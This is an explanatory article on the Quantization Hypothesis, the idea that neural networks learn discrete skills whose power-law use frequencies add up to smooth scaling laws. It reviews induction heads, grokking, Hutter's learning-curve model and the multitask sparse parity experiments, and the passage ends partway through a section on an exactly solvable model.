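# The Quantization Hypothesis: Do Neural Networks Learn in Discrete Units, and How Could We Tell?

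## The hypothesis and the puzzle it addresses

The Quantization Hypothesis is the conjecture that a neural network's knowledge consists of separate, indivisible pieces, each of which the network either has or lacks, and that larger networks do better because they have more of these pieces. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed it in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* to explain why language models improve smoothly on average while particular abilities sometimes appear all at once. They called the pieces quanta, after Max Planck's assumption in 1900 that energy comes in discrete chunks. The name has no other connection to quantum physics, and it is unrelated to the "quantization" that engineers use to store a network's numbers at lower precision.

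### Training, loss and scaling laws

A language model is a neural network that predicts text one token at a time. Tokens are words or fragments of words. The surname "Dursley" can take up three of them, "D", "urs" and "ley". Given the text so far, the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Those probabilities depend on the network's parameters, millions or billions of adjustable numbers that start out random. Training improves the parameters by gradient descent. For each batch of text, a program calculates whether to raise or lower each parameter to reduce the prediction error, then changes them all slightly. Each such update is a training step.

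The usual measure of the error is cross-entropy loss. If the model assigns probability $p$ to the token that comes next, its loss on that token is $-\log p$. The loss is in nats if the logarithm is natural and in bits if it is base 2, and 1 nat is about 1.44 bits. A model that assigns the right token a probability of one half has a loss of 1 bit, or 0.69 nats. A model that spreads its probability evenly over the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, has a loss of 10.8 nats. Researchers usually report the average loss over many tokens.

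This average behaves remarkably regularly. As researchers increase the number of parameters $N$, it tends to follow a power law:

$$L(N) - L_\infty \propto N^{-\alpha_N}$$

Here $L_\infty$ is the loss that would remain at unlimited scale, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The difference on the left is the reducible loss, which more scale can still remove. Taking logarithms of both sides shows that the reducible loss, plotted against $N$ on logarithmic axes, is a straight line with slope $-\alpha_N$. Similar laws, with exponents $\alpha_D$ and $\alpha_S$, describe how the loss falls as the amount of training data or the number of training steps grows.

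The exponents are small, so the gains are slow, though predictable. For Pythia, a family of open models that differ in size but were trained on the same text, Michaud and colleagues measured an $\alpha_N$ of about 0.083 over the six smallest of seven models. With that exponent, ten times as many parameters cut the loss by about 17 per cent, and halving it takes more than 4,000 times as many.

### An ability that arrives abruptly

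Individual abilities often do not follow such a line. A standard example is adding multi-digit numbers, which models can go from failing at to doing within a short stretch of training or a modest increase in size. Researchers call this kind of sharp improvement emergence, and they dispute how much of it comes from the way they score the models. The best-studied case is a sharp improvement during training in a simpler skill, copying.

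Most language models today are transformers, networks built in layers that contain attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied a circuit made of two heads in different layers. The first head writes into each token a record of the token before it. If the text contains "Dursley", which begins with the tokens "D" and "urs", then "urs" carries a record of "D". When "D" appears again, the second head, called the induction head, finds the token with that record and raises the probability of "urs". This works for any pair of tokens, including random pairs that never appeared together in training, so the circuit is a small algorithm rather than a table of common phrases.

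Olsson and colleagues tracked the skill with an in-context learning score, defined as how much lower the loss is on the 500th token of a passage than on the 50th, where the model has less text to go on. The score stayed below 0.15 nats for roughly the first 2.5 billion tokens of training, reached about 0.4 nats by 5 billion tokens, and then stayed there. The final value was nearly the same in models of very different sizes. In terms of probability, the later token's advantage grew from a factor of at most 1.16 to about 1.5. Induction heads formed during the same period. Single-layer models, which cannot build the two-step circuit, showed neither change.

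To test whether one change caused the other, Olsson and colleagues altered the architecture so that a single head could see each token blended with its predecessor. One-layer models then acquired the in-context learning they had otherwise lacked, and deeper models acquired it earlier. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of efforts to reverse-engineer networks, gives this experiment particular weight because deleting a head from a finished model only shows that the finished model needs it. The causal evidence is good for small models, but for large ones the researchers had mostly correlations, and as few as 15 snapshots of a training run.

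The change also left a visible bump in the overall loss curve, the only place where the curve was not convex. Such a visible effect is unusual. Olsson and colleagues pointed out that learning arithmetic, for example, would have a microscopic effect on the same curve because so few tokens depend on it, whereas much text repeats itself. An abrupt change can therefore be real without showing up in the average loss.

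Later work also finds that induction heads form abruptly, but it complicates the rest of the earlier account. In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) found that they could predict the timing from two training settings, the number of sequences per batch $B$ and the length of each sequence $C$. The number of training tokens needed is about $e^{13.26} B^{0.63} C^{0.38}$. This gives about 46 million tokens for batches of 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, and 820 million for batches of 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens. Model size, from 50 million to 7 billion parameters, made no significant difference.

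They also varied how many stretches of the training text contained repeated word pairs. More repetition produced stronger induction heads, and with too little repetition none formed. The heads also tended to form sooner with more repetition, but this trend was too weak to distinguish from chance. That is slightly at odds with a central idea of the Quantization Hypothesis, that how often a skill is useful determines when a model learns it.

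A second complication is that a model can evidently keep a skill while replacing many of the components behind it. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) examined ten training snapshots of each of three models with about a billion active parameters. About two-thirds of the induction heads present at the end of training were already identifiable within the first 0.3 to 2 per cent of training. But the early set of heads overlapped with the final set by only about a third, because some early heads faded or took on other roles while new ones joined. So if copying is a quantum, it is hard to identify that quantum with a fixed set of components.

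### Where the idea came from

In grokking, a small network memorises its training examples and only much later, quite suddenly, starts to get unseen ones right. Nanda and Lieberum (2022), in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, connected this delay to phase changes, in which the loss stays on a plateau, drops steeply and then levels off. They found phase changes in several toy tasks, including adding five-digit numbers and copying repeated random sequences.

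Nanda and Lieberum's explanation was that the parts of a circuit depend on each other. In a task made of random tokens, a head that records the previous token and an induction head that reads the record are each useless without the other. Early in training both are crude, so improving either one barely lowers the loss, and gradient descent improves them slowly. As one gets better, improving the other lowers the loss more, so progress accelerates until the circuit is complete. It is less clear what starts the process, but their best guess was that the random starting parameters already contain weak versions of the parts.

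Under the heading "Phase Changes are Everywhere", they then suggested that large models contain many circuits, and that if each one forms abruptly but at a different time, the many tiny drops in loss add up to a curve that looks smooth. Scaling laws may then reflect the statistics of the circuits. They labelled these ideas speculation, and in a reply to a comment on the post, its author guessed that memorisation is not discrete, and that extra parameters let a model fit all its memorised examples slightly better instead of fitting a few more of them perfectly. The Quantization Hypothesis applies discreteness more widely, since it counts the retrieval of a fact among the possible quanta.

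"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" had already suggested that the phase change might connect the microscopic study of circuits with the macroscopic study of scaling laws. Michaud and colleagues wrote that the induction-head result and Nanda's conjecture had both strongly influenced them. They also compared their picture to Marvin Minsky's older *Society of Mind*, in which a mind consists of many simple, individually mindless agents.

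### The three claims

What Michaud and colleagues added was a statement precise enough to calculate with. It has three parts:

1. Many natural prediction problems break down into an enumerable set of computations, pieces of knowledge or skills that a model must learn to reduce its loss. These are the quanta. They are discrete, meaning that a model has either learned a given quantum or not, and its performance depends on which ones it has learned.
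2. Some quanta reduce the loss more than others, and this gives them a natural order, the quanta sequence. Optimally trained networks learn them in that order. Greater scale takes a network further along the sequence, so its performance depends only on how many quanta it has learned.
3. The frequencies with which models use the quanta for prediction follow a power law.

In symbols, the first claim allows one to describe a network by a string of ones and zeros, a one for each quantum it has learned. Under the second claim the string is a run of ones followed by nothing but zeros, and a single number $n$, the length of the run, replaces it. The third claim concerns the use frequency $p_k$, the fraction of training samples on which the $k$-th quantum improves prediction, a sample being one token together with the text before it:

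$$p_k \propto k^{-(\alpha+1)}$$

The number $\alpha$ determines how fast the frequencies fall. If it is 0.4, the tenth quantum is useful about 25 times less often than the first, and the hundredth about 630 times less often. Given all three claims and a few simplifying assumptions, the reducible loss falls as a power of $n$, so many discrete jumps can add up to a smooth loss curve.

"Discrete" is an idealisation. Gradient descent moves parameters by small amounts, so no skill can appear all at once between one step and the next. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) traced the formation of an induction head, in a minimal version of the in-context learning task, to continuous motion along three directions in parameter space. The hypothesis must therefore mean that a skill is only briefly half-learned and that the network does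 not settle in that state.

The three claims are separate, so evidence for one need not support the others. Skills might be all-or-nothing even if two networks of the same size learn different ones, which would contradict only the second claim. Networks might also start on the most useful skills first but improve at each one gradually, so that the order is real but the learning isn't discrete. If use frequencies fell exponentially instead of as a power law, models could still learn discrete skills in order of usefulness, but the loss would not follow the observed power law. A clean scaling law is also weak evidence for quanta, because a theory in which a network fits many smooth components of a function, each at its own rate, can produce the same power law without any discreteness.

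The first claim combines two ideas, that a task splits into parts and that models learn each part entirely or not at all. The second claim is qualified by the word "optimally", and real training need not be optimal. Usefulness alone also cannot settle the order in which skills are learned if one skill has to be in place before another can help. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) makes this criticism, noting that work on the hypothesis typically treats skills as independent contributions that add up. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) keeps the discrete units but arranges them by dependency, so that simpler routines combine into specialised skills such as debugging a loop.

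### What depends on the answer

Michaud and colleagues argued that if the hypothesis is right, understanding a network reduces to listing its quanta. Researchers could then study each one separately, and perhaps translate it into something like ordinary program code and run the code in place of the network. The list might be enormous, but everything on it would exist in the network. If learning is entirely continuous, any such list would partly reflect how the investigator chose to divide up what the network learned.

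The hypothesis also matters for forecasting. Olsson and colleagues worried that if harmless abilities can form abruptly, dangerous ones can too. The hypothesis offers some hope of warning, because a quantum's place in the sequence depends on how often it would help to predict the training text. If we could estimate that frequency for a skill no model yet has, we could estimate the scale at which the skill will appear. The frequency is hard to estimate because we would have to describe the skill before seeing any network use it. Many tasks would also draw on several quanta, so performance should improve gradually with scale if those quanta are far apart in the sequence and jump if they are close together.

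All of this depends on the first claim. Michaud and colleagues wrote that probably their riskiest assumption was that everything models learn has an underlying discreteness. Large language models typically improve gradually, which fits the hypothesis only if most predictions depend on many quanta at once. Michaud and colleagues conceded that it could be simpler to treat scaling as a smooth process from the start.

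## How discrete units would produce smooth scaling laws

If all three claims hold, the smooth loss curve follows from adding up the loss from each quantum the network has not yet learned. The exponents of the scaling laws follow from how many parameters, how much data or how many training steps each new quantum requires.

### From use frequencies to loss

The third claim gives the use frequencies up to a constant. If every sample relies on exactly one quantum, the frequencies must add up to one, so

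$$p_k = \frac{k^{-(\alpha+1)}}{\zeta(\alpha+1)}, \qquad \zeta(s) = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} k^{-s}$$

The sum $\zeta(\alpha+1)$ is finite only if $\alpha$ is greater than zero. For $\alpha = 0.4$ it is about 3.1, so the first quantum helps with 32 per cent of samples, the tenth with 1.3 per cent and the hundredth with 0.05 per cent.

Michaud and colleagues call a sample that relies on a single quantum monogenic, after traits such as cystic fibrosis that depend on a single gene. They also assumed, to begin with, that every quantum is worth the same wherever it is useful. The loss on a sample is $b$ if the network lacks the relevant quantum and $a$ if the network has it. A network with the first $n$ quanta therefore has the mean loss

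$$L_n = a\sum_{k=1}^{n} p_k + b\sum_{k=n+1}^{\infty} p_k = a + (b-a)\sum_{k=n+1}^{\infty} p_k$$

The second step only uses the fact that the frequencies add up to one. The floor $L_\infty$ is $a$, the loss that remains once the network has every quantum. The reducible loss is the gap $b-a$ multiplied by the share of samples whose quantum is still missing. When $n$ is large, an integral approximates that share well:

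$$\sum_{k=n+1}^{\infty} p_k \approx \frac{1}{\zeta(\alpha+1)}\int_n^\infty k^{-(\alpha+1)}\,dk = \frac{n^{-\alpha}}{\alpha\,\zeta(\alpha+1)}$$

It follows that

$$L_n - L_\infty \approx \frac{b-a}{\alpha\,\zeta(\alpha+1)}\; n^{-\alpha}$$

The frequencies fall with the power $\alpha+1$ but the loss falls only with the power $\alpha$, because the loss depends on all the missing quanta, not just the next one. With $\alpha = 0.4$, a network that has 100 quanta lacks the relevant one on about 13 per cent of samples, and a network that has 1,000 lacks it on about 5 per cent.

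The formula also gives the size of each jump in the mean loss. Learning the $n$th quantum removes about $\alpha/n$ of the remaining reducible loss, which is the quantum's frequency divided by the tail. For $\alpha = 0.4$, the hundredth quantum removes about 0.4 per cent and the ten-thousandth about 0.004 per cent.

The argument does not require every sample to be monogenic, that is, to rely on only one quantum. A sample can rely on several quanta as long as each lowers its loss by a fixed amount, regardless of which others the network has learned. These reductions then add up in the mean loss. The frequencies of the quanta no longer sum to one, but the tail keeps the same shape. The reductions no longer simply add up when the value of one quantum depends on whether the network has learned another.

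### Parameters, data and training steps

Nobody can count $n$ in a language model, so Michaud and colleagues had to connect it to quantities that researchers control. Each connection requires a separate assumption.

For parameters, they assumed that every quantum takes up the same capacity, $C$ parameters. A network with $N$ parameters has room for about $N/C$ quanta, and its reducible loss is proportional to $(N/C)^{-\alpha}$. So $\alpha_N = \alpha$ when data and training time are plentiful.

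For data, they assumed that a network learns a quantum only if the training set contains at least $\tau$ samples that use it. As a precedent for such a threshold they cited the small algorithmic tasks that show grokking. A training set of $D$ samples contains about $Dp_k$ that use the $k$-th quantum, so the last quantum the network learns is the one for which $Dp_n = \tau$. Since $p_n$ is proportional to $n^{-(\alpha+1)}$,

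$$n \propto \left(\frac{D}{\tau}\right)^{1/(\alpha+1)} \quad\text{and}\quad L(D) - L_\infty \propto D^{-\alpha/(\alpha+1)}$$

so $\alpha_D = \alpha/(\alpha+1)$. This is a law for training that goes over the same data many times, until the network has got out of it whatever it can.

If the network sees each sample only once, the limit may instead be the speed of gradient descent. Each training step averages over a batch, and a quantum that helps on one sample in a thousand affects only about a thousandth of that average. The number of steps needed to learn a quantum is plausibly, though not certainly, proportional to $1/p_k$. In that case, if the first quantum takes $T$ steps, the $n$-th takes $Tn^{\alpha+1}$. After $S$ steps the network has about $(S/T)^{1/(\alpha+1)}$ quanta, which gives $\alpha_S = \alpha/(\alpha+1)$. This is the same exponent as for data, but here rare quanta come late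 because they are slow to learn, even if the data contain enough examples of them.

To halve the reducible loss, a network needs $2^{1/\alpha}$ times as many quanta. For $\alpha = 0.4$ that is $2^{2.5}$, or about 5.7 times as many, which by the first law requires about 5.7 times the parameters. The rarest quantum the network has is then $2^{3.5}$, or about 11.3, times rarer than before, so the training set must be about 11.3 times larger to contain enough examples of it. The factor for data is exactly double the factor for parameters for any $\alpha$.

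The Pythia exponent of about 0.083 gives a very different picture:

| | $\alpha = 0.4$ | $\alpha = 0.083$ |
|---|---|---|
| $\alpha_N$ | 0.40 | 0.083 |
| $\alpha_D$ and $\alpha_S$ | 0.29 | 0.077 |
| Parameters needed to halve reducible loss | 5.7 times | about 4,200 times |
| Data or steps needed to halve reducible loss | 11.3 times | about 8,500 times |
| Quanta that cover half of all samples | 3 | about 2,400 |
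| Quanta that cover three quarters of all samples | 18 | about 10 million |

The last two rows show why improvement takes so many resources. When $\alpha$ is 0.4, a handful of quanta provide most of the benefit. When it is 0.083, the frequencies fall so slowly that most of the benefit is spread across an enormous number of quanta, each rarely useful. If language is like this, no short list of skills would account for much of what a large model does.

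Combining the laws for parameters and data eliminates $\alpha$ and gives $\alpha_D = \alpha_N/(\alpha_N+1)$, which researchers can compare directly with measured exponents. This simple model treats parameters and data as separate bottlenecks, which Michaud and colleagues acknowledged is unrealistic because larger networks also learn more efficiently from the same data. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) started from the same two limits to build a law that covers parameters and data together.

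### Hutter's model: learning from a single example

*Learning Curve Theory* (Hutter, 2021) derived the exponent for data before the Quantization Hypothesis was proposed, using a model with no neural network. Hutter wanted to explain why the measured exponents are so small. If a model has a fixed, finite number of parameters to estimate, its error typically falls as $D^{-1/2}$ or $D^{-1}$, depending on how one measures error, but the exponents in deep learning are usually well below one half. Hutter conjectured that any explanation would need data of unbounded complexity, which no finite set of parameters captures completely, and looked for the simplest example.

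In the model, each training example is a single feature, which one can think of as a word, together with a label. The feature fully determines the label. There are infinitely many possible features, and the learner is just a lookup table that stores each one it has seen. It makes an error only when it meets a new one. If $p_k$ is now the frequency of the $k$-th feature, the expected error after $D$ examples is

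$$E_D = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} p_k\,(1-p_k)^D$$

Here $(1-p_k)^D$ is the chance that none of the $D$ examples contained feature $k$, and $p_k$ is the chance that the next one does. The first chance is near zero for features much more common than one in $D$ and near one for much rarer features. The sum therefore behaves like the tail of missing quanta, with a soft cut-off where $p_k$ is about $1/D$. For frequencies proportional to $k^{-(\alpha+1)}$, Hutter obtained an error proportional to $D^{-\alpha/(\alpha+1)}$, which is the data law with a threshold of one.

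Hutter also tried other frequency distributions, and the results show how much depends on the third claim. If there are only $m$ features, all equally common, the error falls exponentially, as $e^{-D/m}$. If the frequencies themselves fall exponentially with $k$, the error falls as $1/D$, a much steeper power law than researchers observe. An exponent well below one needs a long tail of rare features.

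A finite tail can also produce something close to a power law. Hutter took the first 20,469 words of a book from a standard collection of test files and calculated the learning curve for a task in which each word has a fixed label. More than half of the distinct words appeared only once. A power law fitted the curve reasonably well, but for larger $D$ the error fell faster than the fit because the list of words is finite. A finite list of quanta could produce a similar curve, so a power law over a limited range does not show that the number of quanta is infinite.

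If learning a quantum takes many examples rather than one, the scaling exponent stays the same, but quanta are learned more strictly in order of frequency. Suppose a training set is expected to contain two examples of a common quantum and half an example of a rarer one. It will contain no examples of the common quantum about 14 per cent of the time, and at least one example of the rare quantum about 39 per cent of the time. A learner that needs only one example will therefore sometimes learn the rare quantum and miss the common one. Now suppose the learner needs 100 examples, and the expected counts are 200 and 50. Such counts typically vary by about the square root of their size, so the common quantum almost always reaches the threshold and the rare one almost never does. Chance affects the outcome only for quanta whose expected count is within about 10 per cent of 100.

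Learning with a high threshold thus follows frequency closely, as the second claim requires. Michaud and colleagues pointed out that it also gives a less noisy loss curve than Hutter's model. The difference is clearest between networks that have learned the same number of quanta, because chance determines fewer of them when the threshold is high. On a fixed dataset, however, a higher threshold also reduces the number of quanta the network learns, which tends to make the curve noisier.

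Hutter examined a different source of noise, testing on one example at a time, where the learner is either right or wrong. If the expected error is 1 per cent, the standard deviation of a single result is about 10 per cent, so a researcher would have to average far more than 100 runs to see a curve. Averaging the errors over one run solves this problem. The exponent stays the same, and the noise relative to the average shrinks as $D^{-1/(2+2\alpha)}$.

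There is also reason to expect a high threshold for anything more general than a stored fact. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) compares Hutter's features with data that follow a hidden hierarchy of rules. The learner can't get such a rule from a single example. It has to detect a correlation, and in a small sample it can't tell real correlations from chance ones. Error on such data therefore follows an S-shaped curve, staying high up to a critical number of examples and then dropping. Each additional level in the hierarchy multiplies the critical number by a constant factor. This fits the idea of a threshold, but it makes a single $\tau$ for all quanta seem doubtful, since a fact and a deeply nested rule are unlikely to need the same number of examples.

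Hutter called the model "totally unrealistic" as a description of deep learning. It does not generalise from one feature to a similar one, and nothing in it corresponds to network size. Hutter still believed that it captured a true cause of the scaling laws for data, but left open whether its formula for the exponent holds outside the model.

### How much depends on the assumptions

The assumption that every unit reduces loss by the same amount wherever it applies is convenient but not very plausible. Knowing a rare surname may turn a hopeless guess into a near certainty, while knowing a common rule of grammar may only slightly improve a guess that was already decent. Michaud and colleagues worked out two alternatives to this assumption.

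In one, a network without the relevant quantum can do no better than guess the right token at its overall frequency, so its loss on the sample is $-\log p_k$. With the quantum, its loss is zero. Rarer quanta are then worth more when they are useful. For $\alpha = 0.4$, the first quantum saves 1.1 nats per use and the hundredth 7.6 nats. The sum over missing quanta becomes

$$L_n \propto n^{-\alpha}\left(\log n + \frac{1}{\alpha} + \frac{\log \zeta(\alpha+1)}{\alpha+1}\right)$$

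This is the earlier power law with a logarithmic correction. Michaud and colleagues noted that one can ignore the logarithm when $n$ is very large. With $\alpha = 0.4$, however, the slope of the curve on logarithmic axes is only about 0.30 around the thousandth quantum and still only 0.34 around the millionth. The discrepancy is proportionally larger for small exponents. If $\alpha$ were 0.083, the slope around the millionth quantum would be just under 0.05. The curve would still look straight over any range that researchers are likely to measure, but anyone who read $\alpha$ off its slope would underestimate it.

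In the other alternative, the loss without the quantum is again $-\log p_k$, but learning the quantum multiplies the probability of the right token by a constant factor. Samples now differ in difficulty both before and after the quantum is learned, but every quantum reduces the loss by the same amount, the logarithm of the factor. The reducible loss is again proportional to $n^{-\alpha}$, because it depends only on these reductions and not on the absolute losses.

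If the gain per use grows as $k^s$, with $s$ smaller than $\alpha$, the reducible loss falls as $n^{-(\alpha-s)}$. The loss curve therefore depends on the product of how often a quantum is useful and how much it then helps, and we cannot infer the use frequencies from the curve alone.

The resource laws are sensitive in the same way. If the $k$-th quantum needs capacity proportional to $k^r$, a network with $N$ parameters has room for about $N^{1/(1+r)}$ quanta, and $\alpha_N$ becomes $\alpha/(1+r)$. A positive $r$ would mean that rare quanta are more complicated than common ones. But $r$ might be negative if the common quanta are general algorithms and the rare ones are simpler, isolated facts. Likewise, if learning time is proportional to $p_k^{-c}$, then $\alpha_S$ is $\alpha/(c(\alpha+1))$. Michaud and colleagues measured a $c$ of about 0.81 instead of 1, even on a toy dataset they had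 built to fit the hypothesis.

All these changes still produce a power law, but they break the relations between $\alpha_N$, $\alpha_D$ and $\alpha_S$. If real models violate those relations, the assumption of equal capacity or a uniform threshold may be wrong, and networks may still learn in discrete units. Because the exponents can be adjusted in so many ways, agreement with a measured curve is weak evidence for the hypothesis unless someone has measured the capacity, threshold or learning time separately.

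### What a clean curve can hide

The second claim says that a network learns the quanta in order, without gaps. Suppose instead that there is a kind of computation the architecture cannot carry out, or that gradient descent never finds, and that every $M$-th quantum in the sequence depends on it. The network learns the others as usual but never acquires quanta $M$, $2M$, $3M$ and so on. Together, the missing quanta account for a share of samples equal to

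$$\sum_{j=1}^{\infty} p_{jM} = M^{-(\alpha+1)} \sum_{j=1}^{\infty} p_j = M^{-(\alpha+1)}$$

The loss on these samples stays at $b$ however large the network becomes, so the floor of the average loss rises by $(b-a)M^{-(\alpha+1)}$. If every tenth quantum is missing ($M = 10$), the loss stays higher by the full gap $b-a$ on 4 per cent of samples for $\alpha = 0.4$, and on 8 per cent for $\alpha = 0.083$.

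The exponent does not change. The network can still learn a fraction $1-1/M$ of the quanta beyond any point in the sequence, and their frequencies follow the same power law as before, so the reducible loss, measured from the new floor, is still proportional to $n^{-\alpha}$. The constant in front is about 14 per cent lower when every tenth quantum is missing and $\alpha = 0.4$, because the network uses no capacity on the quanta it cannot learn and gets further along the sequence. On logarithmic axes, the line shifts down slightly but keeps its slope.

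A researcher looking at this curve would have no reason to suspect a gap. Nobody knows how unpredictable text is, so researchers usually estimate the floor from the same curve as the exponent. That estimate would include the loss from the permanent failures, which the researcher would mistake for randomness in the text.

The slope changes only if the gaps widen along the sequence. If the network could learn only the quanta at positions 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, $\alpha_N$ would be $2\alpha+1$, or 1.8 for $\alpha = 0.4$. The plot would still be a straight line, and without an independent estimate of $\alpha$, a reader could not tell from the unusual slope that any quanta were missing.

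Forgetting can also leave a permanent deficit that raises the floor without changing the slope. Novikov (2026), in *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems*, analysed a learner that meets one situation after another. Each time, the learner masters the situation with probability $w$ if it is new, or forgets it with probability $u$ if it is familiar. In the long run, the learner can handle only a share $w/(w+u)$ of what it meets. If the frequencies of the situations follow a power law, the approach to that limit has the usual exponent $\alpha/(\alpha+1)$.

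Novikov argued more broadly that the shape of a learning curve mostly reflects how often different situations occur and is weak evidence about the learner's internal structure. Earlier studies of debugging, assembly and repair work had produced the same exponent. Smooth learning of many components can also produce it if their rates follow a suitable power law. Novikov concluded that it is practically impossible to distinguish such mechanisms using measured curves.

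Researchers also cannot tell from the mean loss whether a network has learned all the kinds of quanta that exist. A model might improve predictably over many orders of magnitude and still lack some type of reasoning. To find out, they would have to test for that type of reasoning directly, on samples where it makes a difference.

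## The toy dataset: multitask sparse parity

Nobody has a list of the quanta in natural language, so Michaud and colleagues first tested their model on artificial data whose quanta they had chosen themselves. Their dataset, multitask sparse parity, consists of many small puzzles, some much more common than others. Networks trained on it learn each puzzle suddenly, but their average performance across puzzles improves smoothly. The measured scaling exponents do not quite match the predicted ones.

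### Parity with a hidden subset

The parity of a string of bits is 1 if the string contains an odd number of ones and 0 if it contains an even number. In a sparse parity problem, the answer is the parity of only a few of the bits. The learner sees random strings, each with the correct answer, and has to work out which bits matter. If three bits out of 100 matter, there are 161,700 possible subsets.

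In principle, this takes very few examples. Each one rules out about half of the wrong subsets, so a program that checked every subset would almost always find the right one within 25 examples. The problem is much harder for gradient descent, because knowing only two of the three relevant bits doesn't help predict the answer, which also depends on the third bit, and that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) showed in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* that networks trained on a single sparse parity problem perform at chance for a long time and then improve abruptly.

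Michaud and colleagues combined many such problems in one dataset. Each input starts with a row of control bits, exactly one of which is 1, and the position of that bit identifies the subtask. The task bits follow, and each subtask has its own hidden subset of them, drawn at random. The task bits are uniformly random, but the subtasks follow a power law, with the $k$-th appearing at a frequency proportional to $k^{-(\alpha+1)}$.

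Here is a version with three subtasks, six task bits and $\alpha = 0.4$. The last column gives the correct answer when the task bits are 101101:

| Subtask | Control bits | Task bits that count | Share of samples | Answer for 101101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1, 2 and 5 | 62.7% | 1 |
| 2 | 010 | 2, 4 and 6 | 23.8% | 0 |
| 3 | 001 | 1, 3 and 4 | 13.5% | 1 |

In the full input 010101101, the second control bit is on, so only the second, fourth and sixth task bits count. They are 0, 1 and 1, which add up to 2, so the answer is 0. Flipping the fourth task bit would change the answer to 1, while flipping the first would make no difference. If the control bits were 100, the relevant task bits would be 1, 0 and 0, and the answer would be 1.

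The ability to solve one subtask is one quantum, and every sample is monogenic. A network's loss on a subtask is near zero if it can solve the subtask and 1 bit, the same as random guessing, if it can't. The mean loss in bits is therefore roughly the fraction of samples that come from unlearned subtasks.

### The 2023 experiment

For the main experiment, Michaud and colleagues used 500 subtasks, 100 task bits, subsets of three bits and $\alpha = 0.4$. The most common subtask made up about 35 per cent of samples and the rarest about one in 17,000. The networks had a single hidden layer of 10 to 500 neurons, or roughly 6,000 to 300,000 parameters. Each neuron used a ReLU activation, which outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise. Training took 200,000 steps with batches of 20,000 samples, so a typical batch contained about 6,900 samples of the most common subtask and one of the rarest.

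To study the effects of network size and training time, they drew fresh samples for every batch. To study the effect of data, they fixed a training set of 10,000 to 5 million samples, trained a wide network on it repeatedly, and recorded the lowest loss on unseen samples during training.

The mean loss fell approximately as a power law in all three cases. During training, the loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped, at a different time for each subtask. Each subtask also had a rough threshold of network size and of data that networks had to exceed to learn it. Networks learned the subtasks roughly in order of frequency. The results were noisier for network size than for data, possibly because the random starting parameters influence which subtasks a small network learns. If so, the second claim of the hypothesis, that networks learn quanta in order of usefulness, is only approximately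 true even here.

This proves that ordinary networks, trained in the ordinary way, can produce a smooth scaling law by averaging over many sudden improvements, as the hypothesis proposes. It is not evidence that language has the same structure, because Michaud and colleagues put that structure into the data. They made the subtasks separate, equally complicated and power-law distributed, and marked each input with its subtask. Parity also favours sudden learning, because a network that finds only some of the relevant bits still predicts no better than chance. But they did not build in how networks would divide their capacity. A small network could have become slightly better than chance on all 500 subtasks, but instead it learned the common ones and few of the rare ones.

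The subtasks are also independent of each other. *On the creation of narrow AI* (2025) names this as one of the dataset's main limitations, then introduces a version in which some subtasks build on others.

A later experiment reproduced the basic result. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* trained a network on 64 parity subtasks with two relevant bits each. The drop in the average loss was 22.6 times as broad as the drop on the median subtask. The rank correlation between a subtask's frequency and when the network learned it was −0.80, where −1 would mean that the network learned the subtasks exactly in order of frequency, starting with the most frequent.

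### Where the numbers miss the theory

Michaud and colleagues counted a subtask as learned once the loss on it fell below 0.1 bits. The learning time was proportional to about $p_k^{-0.81}$ instead of the $1/p_k$ assumed in the theory. A subtask ten times rarer than another therefore took about 6.5 times as long to learn, not ten times. Because networks learned the rare subtasks sooner than expected, the loss fell faster, with an $\alpha_S$ of about 0.45 instead of the predicted 0.29. Halving the loss took about 4.7 times as many steps instead of 11.3.

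The learning times explain only part of the discrepancy, since an exponent of 0.81 instead of 1 raises the predicted $\alpha_S$ to about 0.35.

The exponents depend partly on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes. Michaud and colleagues used Adam, a common optimiser that divides each parameter's gradient by a running estimate of its recent size. Parameters that serve only rare subtasks have weak gradients, and Adam plausibly speeds up their learning relative to the rest. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) found that both $\alpha_S$ and $\alpha_N$ on this dataset depend on Adam's settings. With the settings that performed best, both tended to lie between $\alpha/(\alpha+1)$ and $\alpha$. So the subtask frequencies alone do not determine the exponents, even when the data are completely known.

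Michaud and colleagues also varied $\alpha$. The exponent for parameters, $\alpha_N$, should equal $\alpha$, but it was somewhat lower when $\alpha$ was small and somewhat higher when $\alpha$ was large. They suggested that a larger network, besides having more capacity, may be easier to optimise.

The data exponent $\alpha_D$ was substantially higher than $\alpha/(\alpha+1)$ when $\alpha$ was small. Michaud and colleagues thought the cause might be early stopping, which meant recording each network at its lowest mean loss on unseen samples. When a network trains repeatedly on the same data, this loss can start to rise while the network is still learning new subtasks, and early stopping leaves those subtasks out. When they included them, the number of learned subtasks grew approximately as $D^{1/(\alpha+1)}$, as predicted. This supports the assumption that a network needs a certain number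 of examples of each quantum to learn it, and suggests that the error in the predicted exponent comes from the step from the number of learned subtasks to the loss.

*Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* got closer to the predicted exponents with a related set of parity tasks. For three values of $\alpha$, the measured $\alpha_N$ was within 6 per cent of the prediction. The exponents for data were off by 10 to 27 per cent. The fits covered only the part of each curve between an early and a late plateau, and they were sensitive to where that part ended.

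### A model that can be solved exactly

Michaud and colleagues assumed that networks learn each quantum suddenly, but did not derive this from how networks train. *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (Nam, Fonseca and colleagues, 2024) derived it by replacing the network with a much simpler model.

For each subtask they defined a skill function $g_k$. It is 1 or −1, depending on the parity of the relevant bits, if the $k$-th control bit is on, and 0 otherwise. The output of the model is

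$$f = \sum_{k=1}^{N} a_k b_k\, g_k$$

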